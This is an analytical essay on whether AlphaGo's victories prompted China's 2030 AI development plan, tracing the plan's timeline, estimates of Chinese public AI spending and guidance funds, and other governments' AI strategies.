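The best-known evidence that AlphaGo caused the plan comes from two anonymous professors who had advised the government on AI. They spoke to Paul Mozur of the *New York Times* when the State Council released the plan in July 2017. According to Quartz, which summarised the article within days, they said that AlphaGo's wins had "played a role" in the plan's ambitions. This modest claim is probably true, but later writers made it much stronger than the record of how the plan came about supports.

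### How two professors became "government insiders"

Quartz's own article already made the claim stronger, describing China's ambitions in its opening paragraph as "propelled in no small part" by a machine's dominance at Go. Quartz also didn't distinguish between the two matches, so a reader can't tell whether the professors meant Lee Sedol's defeat, Ke Jie's or both.

Later in 2017 Gregory Allen, a fellow at an American security think tank, wrote in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* that for China the Lee Sedol match "was a Sputnik moment". Allen said China had learned from the match that AI would decide economic and military superiority, and that the West was ahead. Allen did not mention the professors or cite any other source. The essay argued for more American funding for AI research, and the claim that China had already been alarmed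 supported that argument. Allen also wrote that China planned to lead the world by 2025, five years earlier than the plan's actual goal.

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) refers to the same professors as Mozur but describes them as having consulted on the State Council's plan itself, a role closer to the decision than advising the government on AI. According to Ding, the match prompted "immediate reconsideration" of AI strategy among officials. Ding is more careful in the rest of the study, calling the match "one turning point" and treating the idea that Chinese AI planning began with the 2030 plan as a myth.

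Kai-Fu Lee's book, from the same year, described a fever across the country at large, not officials' reasons for writing a plan. Roberts and colleagues nevertheless cite it when they write that "two government insiders" called the match a Sputnik moment. The number and the phrase make it very likely that these are Mozur's two professors, and that their role has been overstated for a second time. Readers would take "government insiders" to mean officials who took part in the decision, but a professor who advises on AI may never learn why the leadership wanted a plan. Roberts and colleagues claim less about the match's effect than Ding or Allen do, writing only that it contributed to an increase in focus. A few years later, Meng used the phrase in the title of an essay on the politics of AI in China, *This is China's Sputnik moment* (2023).

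So the retellings rest mostly on what two people told one reporter. The two people may well have been right, and academics in China have good reasons to stay anonymous. But outsiders can't check whether they brought up AlphaGo themselves or were answering a question about it.

### The official account

Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, described the plan's origins at a press briefing the day after its release. According to the State Council Information Office transcript (2017), the plan began in July 2016, when Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's national academies proposed a major AI programme. Xu was a metallurgist and a former mayor of Shanghai. The leadership quickly adopted the proposal and ordered both a long-term plan and a research megaproject. The science ministry, the state planning agency (NDRC) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted the plan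 with several hundred experts. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, approved it before the State Council published it.

Neither Li nor any of the seven journalists who asked questions mentioned AlphaGo. Li's closest remark was that AI could already outdo the human brain in some specialised kinds of game-playing, recognition, control and prediction. When a *Financial Times* reporter asked what Google and similar companies could contribute to China, Li mainly praised how hard they compete for talent. Another reporter asked whether China meant to challenge American dominance, and Li replied that the plan was not meant to challenge any country. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), another vice minister, Wang Zhigang, called the plan a major step in China's strategy of development through innovation.

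The plan's failure to mention AlphaGo is only weak evidence that AlphaGo didn't cause it. Beijing had blacked out live coverage of the Wuzhen match two months earlier, and a plan meant to show China taking the initiative was unlikely to credit an American company's program. In South Korea, by contrast, President Park had openly credited AlphaGo. Li's account is more useful because its dates help show whether AlphaGo came before the decision behind the plan.

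### When the plan began

The decision came in July 2016 or soon after. Most of the other dates below come from Ding and from New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), by two analysts of Chinese technology policy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | Made in China 2025, a ten-year manufacturing programme |
| July 2015 | Internet Plus guidelines, which call for new AI industries |
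| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| March 2016 | Five-Year Plan for 2016–2020, which includes AI among emerging industries |
| May 2016 | Three-year action plan for Internet Plus and AI |
| July 2016 | Xu Kuangdi and others propose a national AI programme |
| 1 September 2016 | Expert committee for "AI 2.0" holds its founding meeting |
| October 2016 | First of three White House reports on AI |
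| February 2017 | AI becomes the 16th national science megaproject |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 8 July 2017 | State Council completes the 2030 plan |
| 20 July 2017 | State Council releases it |

The Chinese Academy of Engineering called the project that grew into the 2030 plan "AI 2.0." A notice about the September meeting, Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), says that the science ministry had commissioned the academy to draw up a strategy for leading in AI by 2030. The target year and much of the technical outline were therefore in place more than ten months before the plan came out. The committee meant to start from big data, group intelligence, reasoning across different media, hybrids of human and machine intelligence, and unmanned systems, and all five appear in the finished plan as research goals for 2020.

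The project may be older than the proposal. Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* covers an article by Chinese researchers, many of whom worked on the plan, and gives the plan's dates as 2015 to 2030. If work began in 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the match can't have started it. The dates are weak evidence of that, because the researchers may have counted from the policies of 2015 or chosen a round fifteen years. The earliest date given by an official is July 2016.

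### Signs that the Seoul match mattered

Xu's group made its proposal four months after Lee Sedol lost, which is about how long a group of senior scientists might take to agree on a proposal and get it to the leadership. By February 2017, the government had also added AI as the sixteenth project on its list of science megaprojects to run until 2030. The original 15 covered subjects such as quantum communication and brain science, but not AI. Ding dates the original list's publication to July 2016, but Li traces it to the Five-Year Plan published in March, so officials had probably settled it before they could react to the match.

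At least one Chinese expert reasoned in public much as Americans had after Sputnik. That spring, Tsinghua University professor Deng Zhidong (2016) published *Suggestions on Developing China's AI Technology and Industry*, which opened with AlphaGo's 4–1 win. Deng argued that competition between countries was intensifying and that the United States had again taken the lead, and called for a national plan for AI. Deng also wanted a Chinese equivalent of DARPA, the defence research agency that the United States set up in response to Sputnik, and an AI version of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Deng called for the same determination that had once given China its nuclear weapons and first satellite.

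In July 2016, the same month as Xu's proposal, the mathematician E Weinan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that AlphaGo marked a new era for AI, according to *Science & Technology Review* (2016). Zhang Wenqiang, who ran an AI laboratory at Fudan, was less impressed. In Fudan Development Institute's *AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, not surprising*, he compared the match to Deep Blue's win at chess, which in hindsight looked like one more step in the history of the field.

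Neither Deng nor E is known to have drafted the plan. Pan Yunhe was much closer to it. A computer scientist at the Academy of Engineering, Pan later headed the plan's advisory committee, and had thanked Xu Kuangdi for making his own work on AI 2.0 possible. In late 2016 Pan described AlphaGo as a breakthrough that had shocked the media and as an example of how a program can turn large amounts of data into knowledge, but it was one of many examples, including crowdsourced brain-mapping and *Pokémon Go*. His main argument was that smartphones, sensors and big data had changed the world AI operates in, and that China's cities, hospitals and factories needed the technology. *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2017), which introduced the project to other researchers in January 2017, repeated the argument about smartphones and sensors but did not mention AlphaGo. Both texts came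 out after the leadership had decided, so they show how an adviser justified the project, which may differ from what persuaded the Politburo.

Military writers took the match more seriously. Ding describes a workshop in April 2016 on the match and its implications for command decisions, with participants from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Three military organisations later joined the office that carries out the 2030 plan. Still, AlphaGo gave these officers a vivid example for a case they were already making. The Chinese military had begun to spend more on AI after 2014, when the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset", a strategy for keeping its lead through new technology.

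Ding also cites figures from the Wuzhen Institute, a think tank with government connections, for searches on Baidu, China's main search engine. Searches for "artificial intelligence" reached their 2016 peak right after AlphaGo's victory. This is good evidence that the public was curious, but it reveals little about what officials were thinking. Another large spike came with the first White House report in October, so if searches count as evidence of AlphaGo's influence, they also count as evidence of the report's.

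### What was already under way

Chinese officials had been writing AI into national policy since at least 2015. The Internet Plus guidelines of that July, which aimed to bring the internet into every part of the economy, called for investment in AI research and for new AI companies. Made in China 2025 included AI among the high-tech industries the country wanted to dominate. The Five-Year Plan came out in the same month as the Seoul match, too soon to have been drafted in response to it.

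The three-year action plan of May 2016 is a harder case because it came only two months after the match. Four agencies, including the NDRC and the science ministry, issued it with the goal of creating an AI market worth hundreds of billions of yuan. It carried out part of a programme from the previous year, so officials had probably started on it before March, though the match may have sped up their work. The 2030 plan cites the action plan as part of its foundation and, in DigiChina's translation, also cites the country's existing research projects on intelligent manufacturing.

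Deng reports that the heads of two Chinese companies, Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, also called for a national strategy at the legislative session that March. The session overlapped with the match, so AlphaGo may have been on their minds, but both companies had been selling AI products for years and had obvious commercial reasons to ask.

Progress in deep learning, the technique of training neural networks with many layers, was behind all of this. The technique had started to work much better around 2012. On a standard test cited by Deng, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, the best program's error rate fell from 15.3 percent in 2012 to 3.08 percent in February 2016, compared with 5.1 percent for people. An expert who followed such results could see the change without a Go match. AlphaGo was itself a product of this progress, so its influence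 on the plan is hard to separate from that of deep learning in general.

Experts also kept campaigning after the leadership received Xu's proposal. In late August 2016, Tan Tieniu, vice president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, called for a plan to guide research over the next decade or longer, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Expert Calls for Long-term Blueprint for China's AI Industry* (2016).

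### The White House reports

In October 2016 the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI. Some analysts have noticed similarities between the reports and the 2030 plan, and Ding suggests that American strategy may have partly inspired how China drafted its own. The Chinese press took notice that month, when Liu (2016), in *Tech savvies' views on China's AI 'fever'* on the *China Daily* website, asked AI specialists about a White House finding that China had overtaken the United States in the number of journal articles on deep learning. One of them was Yu Kai, the founder of the chip company Horizon Robotics, who later joined the plan's advisory committee. Yu thought that China's workforce, capital and potential market would help it stand out.

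The White House report would be a strange Sputnik moment, because it described China as ahead, at least in the number of papers. It also came too late to prompt the plan. By October the leadership had accepted Xu's proposal and the academy's committee had been working for a month. The report could still have influenced the plan's contents or made officials keener to finish it. The drafters did study other countries' plans, according to Li, and they wrote that developed countries were issuing more and more AI strategies.

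### The science ministry's interests

The science ministry also stood to gain from the plan. New America describes it as fairly small but in control of most central government research money. It had also run earlier programmes that produced some of the technology behind AI. Under the May 2016 action plan, it shared responsibility for AI with three other agencies. The 2030 plan put the implementation office under the science ministry alone, and Ding cites a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who saw this as the ministry claiming high technology for itself at the expense of the other agencies. The ministry also commissioned the academy's strategy.

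This would explain why China produced a second national AI plan so soon after the first, which the AlphaGo story doesn't. But it is an inference from who benefited, and no official would confirm it. It also doesn't explain why the Standing Committee agreed. By the time the office opened, the arrangement had expanded to include 15 other agencies.

### Testing each cause

Anything that caused the plan should have come before the mid-2016 decision. If the drafters named a possible cause as a reason for the plan, that counts as evidence for it, although they could have had other reasons they preferred not to name. The hardest question is whether the plan would probably have appeared anyway, and the answers in the last column are judgements.

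| Possible cause | Before the decision? | Did the drafters name it? | A plan without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol match | Yes | Not in public | Yes, probably later |
| Ke Jie match | No | Not in public | Yes |
| Internet Plus and Made in China 2025 | Yes | Internet Plus, as groundwork | Probably, but later |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2016 | Yes | Its megaproject list, as a framework | Yes |
| AI action plan, May 2016 | Yes | Yes, as groundwork | Yes |
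| Progress in deep learning | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Academicians' proposal, July 2016 | Yes | Yes, as the trigger | Probably, but later |
| White House reports | No | Only foreign plans in general | Yes |
| Science ministry's interests | Yes | No | Yes, perhaps from another ministry |

Only progress in deep learning looks indispensable to the plan. China already had an AI action plan, companies and academicians who wanted a bigger one, and a habit of writing long-term plans for promising technologies. Its 2006 science plan, for example, had launched 16 megaprojects. By the end of 2016 it also had an American AI strategy to respond to. The State Council would probably have acted on AI even if Lee Sedol had beaten AlphaGo.

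AlphaGo could easily have affected when the plan appeared. If Lee had won, the academicians might have waited, or the leadership might have been slower to agree. But DeepMind would probably have returned soon with a stronger program, as it did in 2017, so the shock would have come perhaps a year late. A delay of a few months to two years seems a reasonable guess for the plan. Ding's "immediate reconsideration" is too strong, since the proposal took four months and the plan another twelve.

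AlphaGo most plausibly affected how high AI ranked among China's priorities. Roberts and colleagues note that before 2016 Chinese policy treated AI as one technology among many, useful for other goals. Within about a year it had its own megaproject and plan, approved at the highest level. The match was probably how many senior officials learned of deep learning, since a Politburo member would have heard that a machine had beaten a Go champion but is unlikely to have followed error rates in image-recognition tests. The change was uneven, however. A 2016 State Council plan for strategic industries listed AI sixth among 69 tasks, after broadband and radio and television networks.

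### The Ke Jie match came too late

The match in Wuzhen came too late to have triggered the plan. By the time Ke Jie played AlphaGo there in May 2017, the leadership had ordered the plan, the academy's experts had been working on it for almost nine months, and AI was already a megaproject. Premier Li Keqiang had also included AI in the government's annual work report for the first time that year. Ding at one point mistakenly dates the match to May 2016, which would put it before the decision and make it look like a possible trigger.

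The State Council completed the plan six weeks after Ke Jie's last game. That left time to change some wording or speed up the final approvals, but no published evidence shows that officials did either. The match more plausibly affected how foreigners explained the plan. Reporters had covered the match only weeks before the plan's release, and the connection was easy to make.

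## Did money follow China's announcement?

Public money went into Chinese AI after the 2030 plan came out, but probably only a few billion dollars a year at first, while American commentators were quoting tens of billions. Nobody outside the Chinese government can give a firm total. The plan included no spending figure, the finance ministry's accounts have no heading for AI, and some of the largest figures in the press were the fundraising goals of city investment funds. The best estimates cover only 2018, and without matching figures for the years before the plan, we can't tell how much the plan added.

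### Two estimates for 2018

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a study for the Georgetown research centre CSET, Acharya and Arnold (2019) put China's public spending on AI research and development at between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion in 2018. They started from finance ministry accounts showing that central and local governments spent 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) on civilian research in all fields. To estimate AI's share, they examined two grant programmes that publish project descriptions and assumed that the rest of the money was divided in the same way.

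The estimate for basic research was based on grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. Searching for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" turned up 1,268 grants, worth 3.1 percent of the money. The foundation's own breakdown of its main programme gave 1.2 percent for AI, or 3.2 percent with automation included. The estimate for applied research and development, which took 85 percent of the total, was based on descriptions of 594 sub-projects in the National Key R&D Programs. Only 22 clearly involved AI, but the count rose to 85 with anything robotic, autonomous or "smart" included. The calls for proposals did not list funding for each sub-project, so the estimate split each programme's money evenly.

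Estimating defence spending on AI took even more guesswork. The accounts contain 308.8 billion yuan of science spending with no description. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it might be military, that 60 percent of it was for research, and that between 1 and 10 percent of the research money went to AI.

| Chinese public research, 2018 | All fields, billion yuan | Assumed AI share | AI, billion dollars |
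|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.09–0.29 |
| Applied and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 1.6–5.4 |
| Defence | up to 185 | 1–10% | 0.3–2.7 |
| Total | | | 2.0–8.4 |

Acharya and Arnold asked readers to take only the order of magnitude from these figures. They were much more confident that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year. The table supports them, because even $20 billion would have been more than a fifth of all the research money in it, including defence.

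The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that advises the US government, found far less. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) could identify only $138 million of Chinese spending in 2018 that was at least partly comparable with the US government's count of its own non-defence AI research. The American count assigns each project to a single field, so a robotics project that uses some AI goes under robotics. Colvin, Liu and colleagues searched China's Key R&D Programs for AI terms and found 61 projects, many of which had little or nothing to do with AI. Eleven of them, worth $24 million, qualified. The Natural Science Foundation added $32 million.

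The other $82 million came from the AI megaproject, a new programme with a published budget and the clearest case of money following the plan. The science ministry set aside 870 million yuan (about $131 million) for the megaproject's 2018 call for proposals, and Colvin and colleagues classed ten of the call's 16 research tasks as AI. The sum was small and had to cover the full length of the projects, usually three to five years. The ministry published the winners' names but not the size of their grants.

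The IDA and CSET figures are less contradictory than they look. For the same programmes, CSET's method gives $211 million to $452 million, one and a half to just over three times IDA's total. The rest of the gap arises because Acharya and Arnold scaled their shares up to all public research. Colvin and colleagues refused to do this because the two main programmes they studied account for only about a tenth of China's non-defence research money, and they had chosen programmes already known to fund AI. Scaling up anyway with IDA's stricter shares, 1.0 percent for the foundation and 0.7 percent for the Key Programs, gives a civilian total of roughly $470 million, compared with CSET's range of $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion for the same spending. So the definition of AI alone can change the estimate by a factor of ten.

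China was not far ahead of the United States by either method. The US government planned to spend nearly $1 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2020 fiscal year, and the Pentagon planned to spend about $4 billion more. MIT Technology Review pointed out that most Chinese AI money seemed to go to civilian research while most of the American budget went to defence, the opposite of how the two countries are usually described. That may be right, but the estimate of Chinese defence spending is close to a guess.

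CSET's *China's AI spending difficult to compare, harder to assess*, a summary of the IDA study, attributes the missing numbers to "certainly deliberate obfuscation". The evidence for intent is weak. Acharya and Arnold note that public American budgets also usually lack the detail needed to identify AI research.

Civilian research spending in all fields grew about 10 percent after the plan, from 396.2 billion yuan in 2017 to 436.7 billion in 2018, according to the finance ministry's accounts. AI's share may have grown faster, but Acharya and Arnold had too few calls for proposals from other years to check. In testimony on Chinese AI investment, Luong (2024) reported that the Natural Science Foundation put 42.8 billion yuan into basic research in 2023, but that total covers every science. The foundation's new plans for generative AI that December consisted of six projects.

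### Tianjin's 100 billion yuan

The larger sums in the press mostly measured something other than public spending on AI research. In July 2018 a US Air Force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, estimated that "total spending" on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson did not explain the method or say whether the money was public or for research. A year later two writers in *The Hill* compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's $4 billion for AI research, although the first figure was a country's total spending on AI systems and the second was one department's research budget. When CSET's lower estimate came out, the South China Morning Post reported it in *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*.

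Another popular figure was the 100 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) in AI funds that Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, announced in May 2018. The headline of *Tianjin city in China eyes US$16 billion fund for AI work*, a press story that the company Chayora reposted, describes the sum as "dwarfing" the European Union's plan to spend $1.78 billion. But according to the story, Tianjin would raise the money from financial organisations, private companies and "other market players". Colvin and colleagues criticise such comparisons because the Tianjin figure was not annual, was not specifically for research, did not come from the central government and did not appear to be actual spending.

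Tianjin was using a guidance fund, an investment fund that a government body sets up to draw private capital into industries it has chosen. The city had launched a similar one, the Haihe Industry Fund, in April 2017, three months before the 2030 plan. According to Caixin Global's *Tianjin Jumps On Industry-Fund Bandwagon* (2017), the city put 20 billion yuan into the Haihe fund, and banks and other financial institutions promised 100 billion over five years. Burroughs (2017), in *Tianjin government launches $14.5b guidance fund*, instead describes the 100 billion as a target that includes the city's 20 billion.

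The Haihe fund would then invest in smaller sub-funds, each of which would find more investors and buy shares in companies. If everything went well, the total would reach 500 billion yuan, with 4 percent coming from the city. A newspaper could accurately report this as a fund of 20, 100 or 500 billion yuan. It also wasn't an AI fund, since its 17 chosen industries included petrochemicals and marine engineering as well as robotics and data centres.

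In its 2018 announcement, Tianjin promised 10 billion yuan of public money over five years for smart manufacturing, in addition to the AI funds. According to China Daily's *Tianjin invests in intelligent technology to boost economy* (2020), the city had paid out 3.64 billion by 2019. That is about what one would expect at that stage. Other investors had put 37.3 billion yuan into the 911 projects involved. China Daily credits the city's policy with attracting this money, but some companies would have modernised their factories without a subsidy.

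Cities had reasons unrelated to AI for creating guidance funds. In 2014 the State Council restricted local governments' off-the-books borrowing, and Caixin reports that officials set up industrial funds partly to get round the limits. They launched 444 guidance funds in 2016. The boom in these funds therefore began before China's AI plan and largely before AlphaGo.

### What the funds raised and invested

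By early 2020 China had 1,741 government guidance funds, according to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021). The funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 percent of their combined target of 11 trillion. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, Wei, Ang and Jia counted 1,849 funds by 2021. Of these, 480 had reached their target size, and only 633, about a third, had made any investments. The true number of active funds is probably somewhat higher, because Wei, Ang and Jia relied on a commercial database that may miss some deals.

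Much of the money raised was also less private than it sounded. The government sponsor usually supplies 20 to 30 percent of a fund and seeks the rest from what Chinese officials call "social capital", which includes state-owned companies and state banks as well as private investors. In 2016 the National Audit Office examined 235 funds in 16 provinces. Luong and colleagues translate its finding as "only 15% of funds in place actually raised social capital", while Wei and colleagues take it to mean that private capital made up 15 percent of the money raised. The second reading makes more sense because "funds in place" more naturally describes cash than organisations.

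One reason so many funds fell short, a venture-capital executive told Wei and colleagues, is that the best firms have plenty of money and don't want the conditions that governments attach to theirs, such as having to invest in a particular city. Weaker firms accept the conditions but struggle to find other investors. Politics makes this worse, because a local leader earns credit for announcing a large fund and usually moves on within a few years. The successor would rather start a new fund than answer for the old one. Luong and colleagues quote a market research firm on regions that "jumped on the bandwagon" of AI funds despite having few AI companies.

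Some funds reached their targets, and Beijing could supply the money itself when it wanted a fund to do so. The national chip fund founded in 2014, known as the Big Fund, raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase against a target of 120 billion. Its investors included the finance ministry, a state development bank's investment arm and the state tobacco company, and one Chinese commentator found no private capital in it.

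Shanghai's AI fund shows how an announced total can shrink. CGTN's *Shanghai to set up multi-billion-dollar fund to develop AI* (2018) reported that the city said in September 2018 it would launch a fund of about 100 billion yuan. A year later, He's *Shanghai launches AI investment fund* (2019) reported that the fund would "initially be valued at 10 billion yuan". That was itself only a target for the first phase, according to a newsletter from Shanghai's state-assets commission. The 100 billion had become the eventual size of a group of funds.

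Shanghai's finance bureau later published an evaluation of another guidance fund that had backed the AI fund. The city paid 1 billion yuan into this fund, which was for industrial upgrading, in 2017. On average, only 20 percent of that money was in use from 2018 to 2020, but by the end of 2024 the fund had paid 818.5 million yuan into 16 sub-funds. The sub-funds planned to raise 22.7 billion yuan in total and had invested 16.0 billion, less than half of it (7.3 billion) in Shanghai's priority industries. The evaluators rated the upgrading fund "good" but complained that it had never set clear, measurable goals.

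Acharya and Arnold also tried to estimate how much guidance funds invested in AI companies in 2018. They began with 48 funds that seemed to cover AI or other new technology and had a combined target of $628 billion. They assumed that the funds had raised a third of that, or $209 billion, and had invested a fifth of the money raised within the year, as the Big Fund did, which gives about $40 billion. They also assumed that guidance funds favoured AI about twice as much as research programmes did, which put their AI investment at $2 billion to $8 billion. They called these assumptions very generous.

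The top of that range is almost certainly too high. Colvin and colleagues estimate that public and private venture investment in Chinese AI companies totaled roughly $6 billion in 2018, and that total includes the guidance funds' share. Guidance fund investment also isn't the same as research spending, because a company that sells shares to a fund can use the money for salaries, advertising or rent.

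The timing of the funds also suggests that the plan did not cause them. Wei and colleagues found that the number of new guidance funds peaked in 2016, before the plan, as did their combined target, at about 3 trillion yuan. Both then fell, partly because the economy slowed and financial rules tightened. Money within the funds may have shifted towards AI, but the plan did not set off a new wave of funds.

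### Private investment

Kai-Fu Lee puts China's share of the world's AI venture funding in 2017 at 48 percent, which suggests that private money, at least, came in quickly. That share came from relatively few, very large deals, so the figure for the year could depend on whether one of them closed in December or January.

Colvin and colleagues cite the data company PitchBook for a Chinese share of 29 percent in 2018, down from 48 percent the year before. The dollar estimates they collected are between $6 billion and $7 billion a year for both 2017 and 2018, so Chinese investment may have been flat in the plan's first full year while investment grew elsewhere. Part of the drop in share may come from differences between the databases, which don't all count the same companies as AI. Still, anyone who credits the plan with the 48 percent share has to explain why the share was lower a year later.

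Even if Chinese investment had clearly risen after July 2017, it would be hard to tell whether the State Council's plan was the cause. Ding notes that investment in 2014 to 2016 already exceeded that of all earlier years, so it was growing quickly before the plan came out. Deep learning was improving everywhere, and investors in California were excited about it too. Some of the deals that closed in late 2017 must have been under negotiation before the plan was published. As with South Korea's fund, the useful comparison is with the existing trend.

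A better test would compare China with countries that had no such plan, or Chinese AI companies with similar companies that the policy left out. The first comparison is difficult because so many governments published AI strategies at around the same time. The second is more promising, and some economists have tried something like it.

### Studies with a comparison group

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared Chinese AI companies that had government venture investors with those that had private ones. Government funds spread their money more widely across the country than private funds, which clustered in the richer coastal regions. Government funds also picked companies that looked weaker because they had produced less software. After the investment, these companies grew faster than the ones private funds had picked.

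Private investors often followed the government. According to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, 71 percent of the companies with both government and private funding got the government money first. The pattern was strongest when a company's hometown government had backed it directly despite a weak record. Beraja and colleagues suggest that local officials know things about local companies that distant investors don't, so their investment works as a signal to private investors.

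This is some of the best evidence that Chinese public money had an effect, but it has two weaknesses. First, growth rates make small producers look better, because a company with one software product doubles its output by writing a second, while a company with twenty has to write twenty more. Second, officials don't choose companies at random. A city that invests in a start-up may also give it contracts, cheap land or access to data, any of which could explain its growth.

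The order of investment is also ambiguous. A government fund could invest before private investors because its money attracts theirs, or just because it tends to invest earlier in a company's life. Guidance funds in general tend to invest later. Luong and colleagues cite a count in which only about a quarter of the funds' investments went to companies at the seed or start-up stage. If AI is an exception and the funds invest earlier there, the signalling explanation is less certain. The Stanford summary adds that it "remains unclear" whether the innovation was worth the cost.

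This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the 2030 plan. It compares two kinds of investor, so it can suggest that government venture capital helps AI companies, but it can't show that the plan produced any of that capital. A study of cities that the government designates as AI pilot zones could come closer to isolating the effect of policy. An economist would measure, say, AI start-ups in the designated cities and in similar cities without the status, before and after the designation, and attribute any extra growth to the policy. This method assumes that the two groups were following the same trend beforehand. If officials choose the cities where AI is already growing fastest, the designation will appear to work even if it does nothing. Designated cities also have a strong incentive to relabel their software companies as AI companies.

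### The output targets

On paper, China's AI industry has grown much faster than the State Council planned. The targets for core output were over 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, and the industry minister's figure for 2025 was over 1.2 trillion.

Shanghai alone may have met the State Council's 2025 target of 400 billion yuan for China's core AI industry. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Pudong to add 1,000 AI firms in next three years* (2025) puts the AI industry of Pudong, a district of Shanghai, at more than 160 billion yuan, or roughly 40 percent of the city's total. That implies a citywide total of about 400 billion yuan.

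The growth rates give some reason to suspect that the definition changed. If the industry only just reached the 2020 target of 150 billion yuan, it must have grown by an average of 52 percent a year to reach 1.2 trillion in 2025. Starting from the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate of 10 billion yuan in 2017, the average is 82 percent a year for eight years. Meeting the plan's targets required only 21 percent a year after 2020. Some of the difference is surely real growth, since chatbots and the chips that run them became large businesses after 2022, which nobody could have planned for in 2017.

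But since the plan didn't define "core", there is nothing to check the new total against. The Pudong announcement also blurs the term. It gives the current size of the district's "AI industry" but sets a goal of 200 billion yuan for the "core industry's output value", as if the two were the same. To settle the question, China's statisticians would have to publish a list of the companies they count and apply it to both 2017 and 2025. Until then, the safest conclusion is that the industry grew very fast and that the official multiple is unreliable.

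Companies could also have beaten the target with their own money, and some of the largest sums in the last few years have come from them.

### Spending and computing power in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the head of China's planning agency announced a "state venture capital guidance fund". Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* reported that it would bring in $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private firms, an average of $6.9 billion a year for all advanced technology, including AI. By December three regional funds under it had registered and could begin operating, each with a stated value of over 50 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). Together they come to about 15 percent of the $138 billion. This is faster progress than many local funds made, though the three funds may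 not have invested anything yet.

Local governments still use the same method. In January 2026 Shanghai chose 17 sub-funds for chips, biomedicine and AI, including six for AI. The city's three parent funds planned to contribute 4.71 billion yuan of the sub-funds' combined 22.89 billion, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Guidance funds across the country have gathered 7.7 trillion yuan in committed capital over two decades, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. That is well above the amount they had raised by 2020, but committed capital includes money that investors have promised and not yet handed over.

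Company plans are now larger. Alibaba has said it will invest $53 billion over three years in AI infrastructure, Magzter's *US Investors Are Going Big on China AI Despite Concerns in Congress* reports. That is nearly $18 billion a year, more than double CSET's highest estimate for the whole government's AI research in 2018. The comparison gives only a rough sense of how the scale has changed, because Alibaba's figure is also an announcement and data centres cost far more than research grants.

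DeepSeek, the most famous Chinese AI lab, weakens the case for crediting guidance funds with China's progress. Its founder, the hedge-fund billionaire Liang Wenfeng, refused outside money for years, and the lab released its R1 model in early 2025 without any outside investor. Lazarus (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek's first outside investment had come from the Chinese government, after the valuation under discussion had doubled from $10 billion to $20 billion in three weeks. By then DeepSeek had already proven itself, so the state didn't face the much harder task of finding a successful lab early. The Information reported in June that the round had closed at more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). If the state supplied even a tenth of that, it put more than five times as much into DeepSeek as it had budgeted for the AI megaproject's 2018 call.

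Chinese start-ups may also need government funding more than they did in 2017. Since January 2025 the United States has barred its investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies, though they can still buy publicly traded shares such as Alibaba's. A rise in government investment might replace some of the lost foreign capital, in which case total investment would grow by less than the government added.

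American export controls limit which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so another 100 billion yuan would probably buy less computing power in Tianjin than in the United States.

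## Did other governments join a race, and whom were they answering?

More than two dozen governments published AI strategies between 2017 and early 2020, and about half committed no money to them. Their stated reasons had little to do with Go. Canada wanted to keep its researchers, the United Arab Emirates wanted cheaper government, and France worried about both China and depending on American companies. The United States did respond to China's 2030 plan, but its first national strategy came nineteen months later and included no funding figure.

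### The strategies of 2017 to 2019

*An Overview of National AI Strategies* (Dutton, 2018) declared that the race for global leadership in AI "has officially begun". *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a fuller survey published that December, counted 18 strategies, nine with funding and nine that only set out aims, including China's 2030 plan. The United States and Russia had no coordinated strategy.

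In the survey's second edition, *Building an AI World*, Kung (2020) counted 28 strategies by January 2020. Governments had completed 16 of these since the first edition, and eight of those 16 included no funding figure. The totals depend on what qualifies as a strategy. For example, Dutton counted Australia's small programme, while Kung listed Australia among the countries still writing a strategy. Both editions come from CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that runs Canada's strategy. CIFAR calls that strategy the world's first, although South Korea had announced its AI fund a year earlier.

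The main programmes outside China and South Korea were:

| Date | Government | Announced sum | Period | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Canada | C$125 million | 2017–2022 | Jobs, and keeping researchers in Canada |
| March 2017 | Japan | None | – | Productivity, health care, transport and information security |
| October 2017 | United Arab Emirates | None | – | More efficient government |
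| March 2018 | France | €1.5 billion | By 2022 | Independence from foreign technology |
| April 2018 | United Kingdom | Up to £0.95 billion, partly private | – | Productivity and a lead in a new industry |
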